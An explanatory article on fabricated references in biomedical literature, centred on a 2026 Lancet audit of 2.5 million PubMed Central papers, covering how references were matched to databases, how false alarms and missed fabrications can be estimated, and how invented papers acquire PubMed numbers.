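# Fabricated citations in biomedical papers and the 2026 Lancet audit

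## What a fabricated citation is and what the audit set out to count

On 7 May 2026 The Lancet published the research letter "Fabricated citations: an audit across 2·5 million biomedical papers". A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University School of Nursing had automatically checked the reference lists of papers published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. The team found 4,046 references to nonexistent papers in 2,810 articles, and the rate of such references had grown more than twelvefold since 2023, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026).

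The letter has five authors. Topaz, an associate professor who also belongs to Columbia's Data Science Institute, leads a group that develops AI applications for health care. Pallavi Gupta and Zhihong Zhang work at the same nursing school. Nir Roguin is a physician at Tel Aviv Sourasky Medical Center and Ben-Gurion University of the Negev. Laura-Maria Peltonen holds posts at two Finnish universities, Eastern Finland and Turku.

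The Lancet published the audit as a research letter, which is a short report of original findings. The letter went through peer review and ran in the Correspondence section. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) gives its pages as 1779 to 1781. Three pages leave little room for methods, and a full-length article would normally include much of the missing detail. Ella Flemyng, who heads research integrity at Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, acknowledged in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that the team had validated its approach on 500 records and discussed the main limitations. But she added that "we are lacking considerable details about the methods". In her view, confidence in an AI-assisted audit depends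 less on the headline number than on how the team designed and tested the system, how it corrected errors, and whether anyone else could repeat the work.

The letter reports a count that Topaz and colleagues did themselves. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the letter as a systematic review, but it is not one. A systematic review finds, selects and combines all the studies on a question by a stated method.

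### From a reference to a paper

A reference is an entry in the list of sources at the end of a paper. To cite a reference is to point to it from the text, usually with a small number or a name and year. The letter has "citations" in its title, but the team counted references.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) explains that references support a paper's claims, lead readers to earlier work and credit the people who did it. Careers also depend on references, because the best-known measures of scholarly success, such as a journal's impact factor or a researcher's h-index, are based on citation counts. For a doctor reading outside a narrow specialty, supporting claims is the most important purpose. A numbered reference after a statement that a drug lowers blood pressure implies that somebody measured the effect and that the doctor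 can read the measurement.

A reference gives a paper's authors, title, journal, year, volume and pages. Many also include an identifier. A PMID is the number of a record in PubMed, and typing it into PubMed's search box brings up that record. A DOI is a permanent identifier for a publication, made up of "10.", a code for the publisher, a slash and a suffix. A central service redirects the DOI to the publisher's page for the article, even if that page has moved. Neither identifier guarantees that the rest of the reference is correct. An author or a program can mistakenly attach a valid PMID to the wrong title, and the number then leads to a different paper.

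Five services come into the audit:

- PubMed is the free index of biomedical literature that the US National Library of Medicine runs. It holds descriptions and abstracts of papers, with links to the papers themselves.
- PubMed Central is the same library's archive of free full texts. Its Open Access subset contains articles in machine-readable form whose licences allow reuse, and the audit drew its papers from there.
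- Crossref is a non-profit organisation with which publishers register DOIs. For each one they deposit the title, the authors, the date and other details.
- OpenAlex is a free catalogue of scholarly works in every field, which a non-profit compiles from Crossref and many other sources.
- Google Scholar is Google's search engine for academic writing. It crawls the web, so it picks up theses, reports and small journals that the formal indexes lack, though Google publishes no full list of what it covers.

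The team took its papers from PubMed Central and looked up their references in the other four. Together these cover more than 250 million works, Topaz said in ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026).

A failed search does not prove that a reference is fabricated. A reader commenting under the Retraction Watch report tried the Google Scholar links that The Lancet's website attaches to the letter's own ten references, and two returned no match. A shortened or slightly altered title can cause this.

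### Three ways for a reference to go wrong

Imagine that two sleep researchers, Lindqvist and Moreau, published a trial in 2019 with the title "Melatonin and sleep length in night-shift nurses", and that they found no effect. (There is no such trial.)

One later paper lists the trial with the year 2017 and the PMID of an article on knee surgery. This is a reference error, which means the cited work is real but a detail is wrong. It wastes a reader's time, but the reader can still find the trial by searching for its title.

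Another paper gets every detail of the reference right but cites the trial for the false claim that melatonin lengthens nurses' sleep. Baethge and Jergas call this a quotation error and repeat two real examples from a 1985 study by De Lacey and colleagues. In one, the writers stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. In the other, "42 abscesses in 40 patients" was misquoted as 42 patients.

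Another paper lists "Lindqvist and Moreau, 2021, Melatonin dose and recovery after consecutive night shifts: a multicentre trial". In this example, the researchers and the journal are real, and the researchers might well have studied the subject. The reference is fabricated because nobody ran the trial or wrote the cited paper.

The audit counted only fabricated references, which Topaz and colleagues, as quoted by CIDRAP, define as "references whose claimed titles correspond to no existing publication". When a search found a real publication behind a wrong identifier, the team classed the entry as a reference error and left it out of the total of 4,046. The audit could not detect quotation errors, because someone has to read both the citing paper and the source to find one.

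In research ethics, an accusation of "fabrication" implies intent, but the audit's definition does not. It covers a title that an author made up, a title that came with a manuscript from a paper mill (a business that produces and sells fraudulent or low-quality papers), and a title that a chatbot produced and an honest author failed to check. The letter lists all three as possible origins.

Real fabricated citations look much like the imaginary one. The audit's worst example is a 2025 article in an open-access cancer journal about surgical techniques for joining the ureters to the bowel. Of the 30 references the team could check, 18 were fabricated. CIDRAP reported that each fabricated reference fitted the article's narrow topic, named real urologists as authors and was dated 2023 or 2024. A reviewer who knew the field would have recognised the names and so had a reason to trust the references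 without looking them up.

Topaz told ThePrint that the core of the method was a binary check: "Does this paper exist or not?" That describes the question fairly, but answering it is harder than it sounds, because authors abbreviate titles informally and a loosely remembered title of a real paper can be hard to tell from an invented one. The team used AI to separate the two, so the count still depends partly on judgement.

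### Phantoms and errors before AI

Nonexistent authors appeared in the medical literature long before chatbots. *Fictional biomedical bibliographies in the Era of ChatGPT* (Agaimy, 2025) retells the best documented case, that of Dr. O. Úplavici. In 1887 Jaroslav Hlava, a professor of pathological anatomy in Prague, published a paper in Czech on the transmission of amoebic dysentery from people to cats. Its title was "O úplavici" ("On dysentery"), and its subtitle was "A preliminary communication". A Dr. Kartulis summarised it for a German journal the same year. His summary omitted Hlava's name, listed the title as the author, and used the subtitle as the title. Kartulis even referred to his own correspondence with Dr. Uplavici.

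For the next fifty years, researchers around the world credited the experiments to O. Uplavici of Prague. A respected American index of medical and veterinary zoology listed him as having a doctorate. Clifford Dobell, an English protozoologist, discovered the mistake after he went looking for the original paper so that he could list Uplavici correctly in a monograph. He obtained a typewritten copy in 1924 and had it translated. In 1938 he published a mock obituary of Dr. Uplavici, which described him as "a pure Czech with a Greek father and a German mother".

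By the audit's definition this was a reference error, because Hlava's paper existed and only the author's name was wrong. A title search might still have failed, since the summary had lost the real title. The error spread in a way that still happens today. Authors copied the entry from one another without opening the paper, and each copy made the next one look safer.

Other references pointed to sources that did not exist. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* opens with a decades-old warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of The New England Journal of Medicine, that the sources behind reference numbers might be misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable "and occasionally even imaginary". He gave no figure for the imaginary ones.

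Topaz and colleagues write in their letter that about one in four references in medical journal articles contains ordinary errors, which they take as confirmation that checking references is not a standard part of peer review. The estimate comes from *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), which pooled 28 studies covering some 7,000 references and found an error rate of 25.4% (95% confidence interval 19.5% to 32.4%). Nearly half of the errors were major, meaning the source did not support the claim at all.

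For that estimate, though, Jergas and Baethge counted only quotation errors, not misspelled names or wrong page numbers. They also excluded references too garbled to trace, which would have removed anything resembling a fabricated reference. The figure supports the view that reviewers seldom open the sources a manuscript cites. It doesn't show whether they check that the sources exist, which is much quicker to do.

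In their 2025 update, which covered 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations, Baethge and Jergas found errors in 16.9% of quotations, or roughly one in six, and major errors in 8.0%. This rate is lower than the one in the earlier analysis because the calculation changed. The earlier analysis mostly divided the errors by the number of references, and the update divides them by the number of times the papers cited those references, which is larger. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the 28 older studies in the new way, they got 17.0%, and they found no trend over time.

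Fabricated references are much rarer than unsupported quotations. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000, while about one quotation in twelve is wholly unsupported by its source. The audit missed some fabrications and the two rates have different denominators, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The comparison partly supports a complaint by Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University. He told Retraction Watch that the analysis was "simplistic" and its target "low-hanging fruit". He sees a bigger problem in AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete but not wholly invented, and said "we are far from being able to even detect them".

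Topaz justifies counting fabricated references, the rarer fault, by their effect on readers. He told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, an interview for China's National Business Daily, that the older mistakes were mostly careless ones, such as a wrong page number or a misreported finding, and that the article itself was real. A reader who doubts such a claim can open the source and find the mistake, but a fabricated reference has no source to open, so the chain of evidence stops. Fabricated references are also more practical to count, because a computer can check whether millions of references exist, while nobody has a comparable tool for checking whether each source supports the sentence that cites it.

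### How the project began

Topaz came to the subject through his own mistake. He had used an AI chatbot to polish a commentary that he meant to submit to a journal. Chatbots run on large language models, which write text by predicting what comes next and can produce a convincing reference to a paper that was never written. Topaz knew this, and he told 林 that he had gone through all his references for that reason. After several rounds of revision and checking, the journal's editor questioned a false reference that the chatbot had inserted and Topaz had missed.

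In all the press accounts, the tool added the reference and the journal caught it, but the details differ. Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, describes the manuscript as Topaz's latest research and says the journal's query came a few weeks after submission. In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, the reference got past several layers of peer review before the editor noticed it. "I felt deeply embarrassed," Topaz told Bove, and he wondered what happens to people who do not study AI for a living.

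One anecdote cannot show how often this happens, or how often an editor misses it. Topaz told 林 that nobody had measured what share of false references ends up in published, peer-reviewed papers. He expected the share in any one batch of papers to be too small for a handful of cases to give a reliable rate or show whether it was changing. So the team examined 2,471,758 papers containing 125,615,773 references, according to HealthDay (2026).

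## Matching 97 million references to the databases

The papers in the audit had about 51 references each on average, or 125.6 million in total, which was too many to look up by hand. Even a program cannot simply search Google Scholar for every title, because the site has very tight defences against bots, as Tay (2025) points out in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. The team therefore used a quick comparison to deal with nearly all the references and ran slower checks only on those that looked wrong.

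### From full text to identifiers

PubMed Central stores its articles in XML, a format that uses labels called tags to mark what each piece of text is. A sample journal reference in NLM's *Two Citation Styles* has separate tags for the year, volume, issue, first page and last page. Tags usually let a program find the title directly, whereas in a PDF it has to infer where the authors' names end and the title begins.

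The tags are not perfect, because software at the National Library of Medicine produces many of them by splitting up the text of each reference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a separate audit that starts from titles instead of identifiers, used 374,807 recent papers from the same archive. According to *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, 92.4% of the references were already divided into fields, and the rest were plain strings of text.

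Topaz and colleagues kept only the references with a PMID, which left 97.1 million of the 125.6 million (77%). This filter makes the next step much easier, because each PMID leads to exactly one record and the program doesn't have to search. It also excludes most books, reports and websites, which PubMed does not index, and any fabricated reference without a PMID.

Accounts differ slightly on which references this filter kept. HealthDay and Practical Neurology report that it kept those with a PMID, while Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, write "a DOI or PubMed ID". The team did use DOIs in some way, since it fetched records from Crossref, which files them by DOI. Most likely, DOIs were a second way to look up the details of references that already had a PMID.

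A reference to a paper that doesn't exist can still include a PubMed number (PMID). Kathryn Weber-Boer of the research-data company Digital Science told Nature that AI makes up DOIs for both genuine and fabricated references, so one possibility is that it makes up PMIDs too.

Software could also have added the PMID later. NLM's *Tagging References* explains that citation-matching services use the tagged details of a reference, such as the journal's name, to turn it into a live link. If a fabricated reference gives a real journal, volume and page, a service that relied on those details could attach the PMID of whatever article starts on that page. A commenter on the Retraction Watch report argued that most PMIDs on fabricated references got there in roughly this way, since few journals ask authors to supply them. The commenter had no data, but the idea fits Tay's warning that overly loose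 matching can link an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title or author.

Either way, the PMID leads to a paper other than the one in the reference list. The audit depends on that mismatch.

### Comparing the printed title with the record

For each of the 97.1 million references, the program fetched the record linked to the identifier and compared it with the details printed in the citing paper, using what CIDRAP calls "text-similarity scoring". If the two matched, the program did not check the reference any further. The imaginary paper that cites Lindqvist and Moreau's melatonin trial with the correct details, but in support of a false claim, would therefore pass the audit at this step.

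The program can't insist on identical text, because genuine references contain misprints, missing subtitles and different punctuation. It needs a score for how alike two titles are and a threshold below which it flags the reference. None of the published accounts of the audit gives its formula or its threshold, so the calculation below is only an illustration. It uses a common measure, the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another:

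similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ number of characters in the longer title)

Identical titles score 1, and titles with nothing in common score 0. The imaginary trial's title, "Melatonin and sleep length in night-shift nurses", has 48 characters including spaces. A different imaginary paper, "Melatonin and sleep quality in night-shift nurses", has a title of 49 characters. Turning "length" into "quality" takes six edits, five before the shared "t" and one after it. The similarity is 1 − 6/49, or 0.88.

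The table compares three printed titles with the record of the real trial.

| Title printed in the citing paper | Edits | Similarity | What the author cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melatonin and sleep lenght in night-shift nurses | 2 | 0.96 | The real trial, with a misprint |
| Melatonin and sleep quality in night-shift nurses | 6 | 0.88 | A different paper |
| Melatonin in night-shift nurses | 17 | 0.65 | The real trial, with a shortened title |

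With a threshold of 0.9, the program correctly accepts the misprint and flags the different paper, but it also wrongly flags the shortened title. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 fixes that error but lets the different paper pass. No threshold sorts all three correctly, because the shortened title of the right paper scores lower than the full title of the wrong one. Comparing authors and years too would help in some cases, though fabricated references often name real researchers.

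Existing tools have the same trade-off between missing faulty references and flagging genuine ones. Badalova and Mayr tested five reference checkers on 104 references, 71 genuine and 33 faulty. RefChecker missed one of the faulty references but flagged 36 of the genuine ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged 20 genuine references but missed 15 faulty ones.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did publish their threshold in *GhostCite*. They checked references from AI and computer-security conferences with a score based on Levenshtein distance, and flagged any that scored below 0.9. They chose 0.9 because only 0.4% of references in real papers scored 0.9 or lower, compared with 50.3% of references that language models had written on request.

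A rate of 0.4% applied to 97.1 million references gives about 390,000, nearly a hundred times the 4,046 that the audit finally counted as fabricated. The number of first-round flags in the audit may have been quite different, because tagged XML should produce fewer garbled titles than the PDFs that Xu and colleagues used, while comparing each reference with a single identifier adds a flag for every wrong PMID. Still, this rough figure agrees with what Topaz told 林, that false alarms were the hardest technical problem because even a tiny error rate produces many of them at this scale.

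A flag is also less reliable when bad references are rare. Xu and colleagues hand-checked 400 flagged references from lists written by language models, where about half of all references were bad, and confirmed that 392 were bad. They then applied the same threshold to 2.2 million references in published papers, where bad ones are rare. The program flagged 2,530, which sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking. More than half, 1,301, were real papers, another 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources, and only 739 were invalid.

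This stage would also flag two of the imaginary references. One gives the title of the melatonin trial with the PMID of an article on knee surgery, so the two titles have little in common. The other is the invented "Melatonin dose and recovery after consecutive night shifts: a multicentre trial". Suppose a matching service has wrongly given it the PMID of Lindqvist and Moreau's real trial because of the authors' names. The invented title has 79 characters and the real one 48, so turning one into the other takes at least 31 edits, and the similarity can be no higher than 0.61. The shortened but genuine title scored 0.65, so it is almost impossible to tell an invented paper from a carelessly shortened reference by these scores alone.

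### Setting aside parsing faults and short titles

Flagged references then went through a series of filters, which CIDRAP mentions but does not list. The filters probably target parsing faults, which occur when software puts the wrong text in a field, such as the journal's name where the title should be. A reference that is printed correctly can then score close to zero against the correct record. Zhao and colleagues had this problem often enough that they used a language model to extract the titles of unmatched references again from the raw text.

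Shortened titles are harder to match, so the team used AI for them. Xu and colleagues give a real example from a 2021 conference paper, which cites Kenny and Keane's "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR". Searches in Google Scholar and the computer-science index DBLP found nothing, because the published title spells out "Artificial Neural Networks" and "Case-Based Reasoning" and continues with a long subtitle.

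Simple rules can match some of these references. Zhao and colleagues accept a match if the shorter title has at least ten letters or digits and the longer one begins or ends with it. This works when an author has dropped the subtitle. It fails for Kenny and Keane, where matching the titles requires knowing what the abbreviations stand for, and for "Melatonin in night-shift nurses", where the missing words come from the middle. A language model can handle both. In the audit, it should classify "Melatonin in night-shift nurses" as a short form of the trial's title and the reference as genuine. The knee-surgery mismatch and the invented multicentre trial should stay on the list, since neither printed title is a short form of the title in the record.

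### Searching the four databases

So far the program has only established that a reference does not match its identifier. The team then searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar to find out whether the cited paper exists elsewhere.

The other three databases are used to find real works that PubMed does not index. An author might cite a thesis or an article in a small journal, and a matching service might then attach the PMID of some other paper. A PubMed search for the cited title would find nothing, even though the work exists.

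But Google Scholar's broad coverage can include papers that do not exist. When it cannot locate a work that a paper cites, it may still create an entry for it, labelled "citation" and usually without a link to any text. Tay describes an entry for a nonexistent paper that had 43 citations, some from papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was available. Xu and colleagues found a similar case, a supposed 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips. It appeared only in these citation entries, and its volume and page numbers did not match the journal's records for that year. According to Tay, OpenAlex does not create such entries.

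A checking program therefore needs a policy on citation entries, and any policy will produce some errors. Accepting them all would let through fabricated references that other authors have copied, while rejecting them all would exclude real works that exist only in print. Zhao and colleagues accept an entry if it has at least three citations, so that a fabricated reference cannot pass just because Google Scholar has indexed the paper that cites it. The published accounts of the Lancet audit do not describe how the team handled these entries. If the team accepted them freely, the total of 4,046 leaves out some of the most widely copied fabrications.

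Under the final rule, a reference is fabricated if the cited paper can't be found anywhere, and a reference error if the paper is found under another identifier. "Melatonin and sleep length in night-shift nurses" is in PubMed under its own number, so the reference with the knee-surgery PMID is a reference error. The search for the multicentre trial finds nothing, so that reference is counted as fabricated.

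"Reference error" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. A reference with the right title and PMID but the wrong year might not be flagged, depending on how much weight the scoring gave the year.

The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* (2026) describes a reference as fabricated if its title was in none of the four databases. This leaves out the condition that the reference must first have failed to match the record behind its identifier. It also suggests that the team searched all four databases for all 97.1 million titles, whereas in CIDRAP's account the team searched them only after applying the filters. The phrase "97.1 million verified references", which appears in most of the coverage, can also mislead. It means that the program checked these references, not that it found them all to be genuine.

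### Using a language model to catch language-model errors

A language model helped decide which references reached the final step, a search for the cited paper in databases. Topaz told ThePrint that this search, "not AI judgment", is "the core of our detection", and whether a title is in Crossref doesn't depend on a language model. But language models invent references themselves, and the model's mistakes in the earlier selection could still affect the count.

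The model's reliability depends heavily on what the team asked it to do. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models with online search switched on a list of 100 references, half of them valid, and asked whether each one was valid. The models were right 38% of the time on average, which is worse than chance. The best of them, Baidu's ERNIE, reached 56% by rejecting all 50 invalid references and 44 of the 50 valid ones.

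A later test, reported by The Decoder, had very different results. Under controlled conditions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 caught about 91% of fake citations and rejected none of the 3,586 genuine ones. CiteAudit, a purpose-built system in the same test, caught all 2,500 fakes but wrongly flagged 167 genuine references. The two studies used different models, references and set-ups, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from better models. Still, readers can infer very little about how well references were screened from knowing only that "AI" screened them.

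The audit's question was also narrower than the one in either test. To decide whether a printed title could be a short form of the title in a record, a model needs both titles and a fair knowledge of abbreviations. It does not need to recall which papers exist, the step at which models fail when they invent references. If the team's prompt contained both titles, as seems likely, the poor results in *GhostCite* are weak evidence of how the screen performed.

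The screen can still make mistakes because AI-generated references often combine pieces of real publications. Joe Shockman, who runs the reference-checking company Grounded AI, told Nature that he calls them "Frankenstein" citations. A title built from pieces of a real one looks a lot like a careless abbreviation of it. If the model wrongly accepts such a title as genuine, the reference never reaches the database search, and no later step would catch the error. If the model wrongly flags a genuine short title, the search may still find the paper, although it is likely to miss heavily abbreviated titles such as Kenny and Keane's. The screen's errors could therefore make the final count either too low or too high.

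Topaz told 林 that independent human reviewers then checked the results and put the system's precision at 91%. The published accounts do not name the model that did the screening. The Decoder notes that the team used Anthropic's Claude to develop code and check grammar, which are separate tasks. Other researchers cannot test how lenient the screening was without the model's name, the prompt and the list of references it set aside.

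## Estimating false alarms and missed fabrications

The audit found about one fabricated reference in every 24,000 it checked. When fabrications are this rare, a check can be right almost every time and still give a useless count of them. A program that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 genuine references would raise about 97,000 false alarms over 97.1 million references. If it also caught 4,046 real fabrications, they would make up only 4% of the references it flagged.

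A check's specificity is the share of genuine references it leaves unflagged, which is 99.9% in this example. Its precision is the share of flagged references that are fabricated, which is only 4% here. The two figures differ so much because genuine references vastly outnumber fabricated ones.

Topaz and colleagues report a precision of 91%, which required a specificity of about 99.9996%, or one false alarm for every 267,000 genuine references. It would be very hard to confirm a specificity that high by running the system on references known to be genuine. In the test of GPT-5.2 that The Decoder reported, the model rejected none of 3,586 genuine references. But a model that wrongly rejected one in 1,200 would still have about a 5% chance of the same result, and it would raise some 81,000 false alarms on the audit's references.

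Checking the flagged references by hand is much easier because there are only a few thousand. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, shows what can happen without a careful check. In January 2026 İlter had reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. After a reader asked how that figure fitted the paper's own breakdown of the failures, İlter rechecked the data. The program had read the references from PDFs, where a lost space could join a DOI to the next word and make a working identifier appear invalid. Of the 939 entries it had labelled phantoms, 208 matched no reference in the papers and were probably scraps of tables and captions, and none of the other 731 was fabricated.

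İlter then read the same papers' reference lists from the authors' source files and judged the doubtful entries individually, with help from an AI assistant. This time, 13 of 9,012 checkable references (0.14%) turned out to be fabricated. The original program had caught none of the 13, partly because it had extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers. Its precision and its recall (the share of all fabricated references that a check finds) were therefore both zero.

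The Lancet audit read tagged XML, which avoids most of these extraction faults, and people did check a sample of its results.

### What the 500 checked entries show

Human reviewers judged 500 entries, and 91% precision means they confirmed about 455 as fabricated. If the same share holds for all 4,046 entries, about 3,680 are fabrications and 360 are false alarms.

This calculation assumes that the team drew all 500 entries at random from the references its system had finally flagged. The published accounts don't describe the sample, and Flemyng, Cochrane's head of research integrity, mentions only "500 records" in her comments to Retraction Watch. But precision is a share of flagged references, so a sample of flagged references is the natural reading.

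A sample of 500 also leaves some room for chance. A standard way to express that is the Wilson score interval, where p is the observed share, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.91 and n = 500, the interval runs from 88.2% to 93.2%, so the audit's total would contain about 3,570 to 3,770 actual fabrications. If only 250 of the 500 entries were flagged references, the interval would widen to 86.8%–94.0%, or about 3,510 to 3,800 fabrications. Sampling error is therefore a small problem.

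The reviewers' method could matter more. Like a program, a person can conclude that a paper does not exist only after failing to find it. Reviewers who searched the same four databases would miss the same obscure theses and print-only articles, and would confirm some false alarms as fabrications. After the automatic checks, İlter had 326 doubtful references to settle, and 19 were real works missing from the queried indexes. Finding such works can require searching publishers' pages and the wider web.

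The audit's early figures offer a rough check on the 91%. In 2023 the rate was about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers, according to HealthDay. If all of those were false alarms, and false alarms continued at the same rate per paper, the 2.47 million papers would contain about 990 false alarms, a quarter of the total. Precision would then be about 76%, and it is unlikely to be much lower unless false alarms became more common after 2023.

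Zhao and colleagues based their method on this reasoning. They measured how many references were unmatched before ChatGPT came out, treated that as their program's normal error rate, and counted only the excess in later years. The Lancet audit starts in January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, so it has no earlier baseline to subtract. Its early 2023 papers are the nearest substitute, since most were submitted before the release.

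A total of 360 false alarms makes little difference to the overall count, but it matters a great deal to the affected authors. If each false alarm were the only flagged reference in its paper, 360 of the 2,810 listed papers, or 13%, would contain no fabricated references. An editor who sees a flag should therefore look for the cited paper before making an accusation.

### Why precision says nothing about recall

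The reviewers looked only at what the system had flagged, so they could not learn anything about the fabrications it had missed. Practical Neurology lists this among the audit's limitations. The table shows how much uncertainty this leaves, with every row assuming 3,680 confirmed fabrications and 91% precision.

| Recall | Fabricated references among the 97.1 million | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4,090 | 410 |
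| 50% | 7,360 | 3,680 |
| 10% | 36,800 | 33,120 |

A random sample of unflagged references would not help much in estimating missed fabrications. At 50% recall, only about one unflagged reference in 26,000 would be fabricated, so a sample of 500 would have less than a 2% chance of including one.

The team could instead sample the references that failed the first title comparison but that a later filter cleared. İlter's results suggest that many of the missed fabrications would be there. The first automatic pass in the re-audit produced 49 candidates for fabrication, but only five were among the 13 that İlter finally identified, a precision of 10% and a recall of 38%. The program had classed the other eight fabrications as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works.

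Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine pieces of real publications into one that doesn't exist. Two of the nine carried the correct identifier of the work they distorted. One had the right preprint number for a well-known paper on a method called Self-Refine, but a made-up author list and "with GPT-4" added to the title. In the Lancet audit, a reference like that might have passed the first comparison, since the identifier leads to a record with a very similar title. If it failed, the language model that screened for informal titles could still have cleared it.

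A more direct way to estimate recall would be to plant known fabrications among the references and count how many the system flags. The planted references would have to resemble the fabricated ones in published papers, including those with chimeric titles, or the test would be too easy.

Recall may also fall over time. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that lead to no real publication but already appear as references in other papers. The rate has climbed steeply since 2024 in all four collections they studied. Any check that accepts such an entry as proof that a paper exists will miss more fabrications as authors copy them.

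All of this concerns references with a PMID. The requirement to have one probably hides more fabrications than the later steps do.

### How an invented paper gets a PubMed number

A nonexistent paper has no PMID, so every fabricated reference in the audit must have carried the PMID of another article. The number of fabrications the audit could detect depends on how often fabricated references carry another article's PMID.

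A wrong PubMed number may come from the language model. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an early test by Alkaissi and McFarlane in 2023, in which ChatGPT produced five references on a medical topic. It reports that none of the five titles existed and that their PubMed numbers belonged to unrelated papers. Such a number would reach the audit only if the author copied it into the manuscript and the journal kept it through typesetting.

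The other possible source is software that adds PMIDs after the author has finished. The commenter at Retraction Watch who proposed this called the numbers "force-matched". This is a hypothesis, but technical documents show that the necessary tools exist.

PubMed Central has long added missing PMIDs to references. *PubMed Central (PMC)* (Beck and Sequeira, 2002) describes how the archive's software sent PubMed the journal, year, volume, first page and an author's name for each journal reference that lacked a PMID, but not the cited article's title. If PubMed returned a PMID, the software stored it with the reference. The software looked up only missing PMIDs, so a wrong one from the publisher could presumably stay in place.

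That account is more than twenty years old, but later ones are similar. NCBI, the part of the National Library of Medicine that runs the archive, reported in 2013 that a program was searching the full text of articles for references to PubMed papers and rechecking each article about every two months. Jessica Chan, also of NCBI, later described a rebuilt version of PubMed's batch matching tool, which still takes the journal, year, volume, first page and author, with no field for the title.

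Publishers add PMIDs as well. Inera's editing program, eXtyles, sends every journal reference in a manuscript to PubMed's batch tool. When the title in PubMed differs significantly from the author's, the program's correction mode leaves the reference unchanged and inserts a warning for the editor. An attentive editor could catch a fabricated reference this way. Inera's *PubMed Reference Checking & Correction* also describes a simpler feature, included in a basic version of the software, that only adds a link when it finds a match. Inera says the matching in another product, Edifix, is "more lenient with mismatching article title and author information" if most of the other details agree exactly.

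A reference to the invented paper "Melatonin dose and recovery after consecutive night shifts: a multicentre trial" could give the author name Lindqvist, a real journal, the year 2021, volume 44 and page 310. A PubMed-type matcher would receive all these details but not the title. If no article starts on page 310 of that volume, the matcher should find nothing. If another article does start there, the result depends on how strictly the matcher treats the author's name. Inera lists a problem with the first author's name among the reasons PubMed may fail to find a reference, so a wrong name can block a match at least some of the time.

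A reference with made-up page numbers will usually not get a PMID, but one that copies the journal, volume, page and author of a real article and changes only the title could match perfectly. Forced matching can explain how some fabricated references, especially chimeric ones, got PMIDs, but it would leave many others without one.

Looking up the PMIDs could also help distinguish the two explanations. If matching software supplied the PMID, the number should usually lead to an article in the journal and year printed in the reference. If a language model made it up, the number should lead to an unrelated article, as in Alkaissi and McFarlane's test. Topaz and colleagues could check this for all 4,046 references using the records they have already fetched. The published accounts of the audit do not report such a check.

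Until somebody does it, matching software seems the more likely source of most of the numbers. As the commenter pointed out, few journals ask authors for PMIDs, yet 77% of the references in the audit had one. Software must have added a large share of those, and it would have processed the fabricated references the same way.

Both explanations imply an undercount, because the audit includes a fabricated reference only if it has picked up another paper's PMID. The overall recall is the share of fabrications that have a PMID multiplied by the share of those that the system catches. As an illustration, if 20% had a PMID and the system caught 70% of those, the overall recall would be 14%, and the 3,680 confirmed fabrications would imply a total of about 26,000.

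### What the filter left out

The filter removed 28.5 million references, or 23% of the total. Topaz and colleagues describe these as mostly websites, books and grey literature (reports, theses and other work published outside journals and commercial presses). Much of this material would lack a PMID.

Other figures suggest that websites and similar sources explain only part of the 23% gap. Across their four collections, Zhao and colleagues matched 95.1% of references to a scholarly database at the first attempt. Removing entries that did not look academic cut the unmatched share from 4.9% to 2.33%, so those entries made up only about 2.6% of all references. The collections include social science and physics, and biomedical papers may differ, but non-academic sources are unlikely to account for most of the gap. The rest probably includes books, articles in journals that PubMed does not cover,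 and genuine references that the software failed to match because of a misprint.

Even if the excluded references are mostly websites, books and grey literature, that does not show how many are fabricated. If 99.9% of them were genuine, the remaining 0.1% would be 28,500 fabrications, about seven times the audit's total. The actual number could also be far smaller.

The fabrication rate is probably higher among the excluded references than among those the audit checked. A matcher that searches by journal, volume and page will find a PMID for nearly every correct reference to a PubMed article, but will fail on most references with invented details. The filter therefore removes fabricated journal references much more often than genuine ones. Zhao and colleagues, who did not require a PMID, reported a much higher rate in the same archive.

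The commenter argued that the most blatant fakes are probably in this group, citing a 2025 materials-science article. At least nine of its references appeared to be AI inventions with DOIs that did not work, and one listed "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" as authors. The commenter searched for references listing both names and found more than 300 other suspicious articles, though nobody has confirmed how many contain fabricated references. A person can easily recognise an entry with placeholder authors and a dead DOI, but such entries are the least likely to receive a PMID and so be counted.

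That materials-science article was outside the audit for another reason, since it was behind a paywall and PubMed did not index its journal. The team scanned only the Open Access subset of PubMed Central. The rate of one in 277 applies to this subset, although Retraction Watch's headline gives it for "PubMed-indexed papers".

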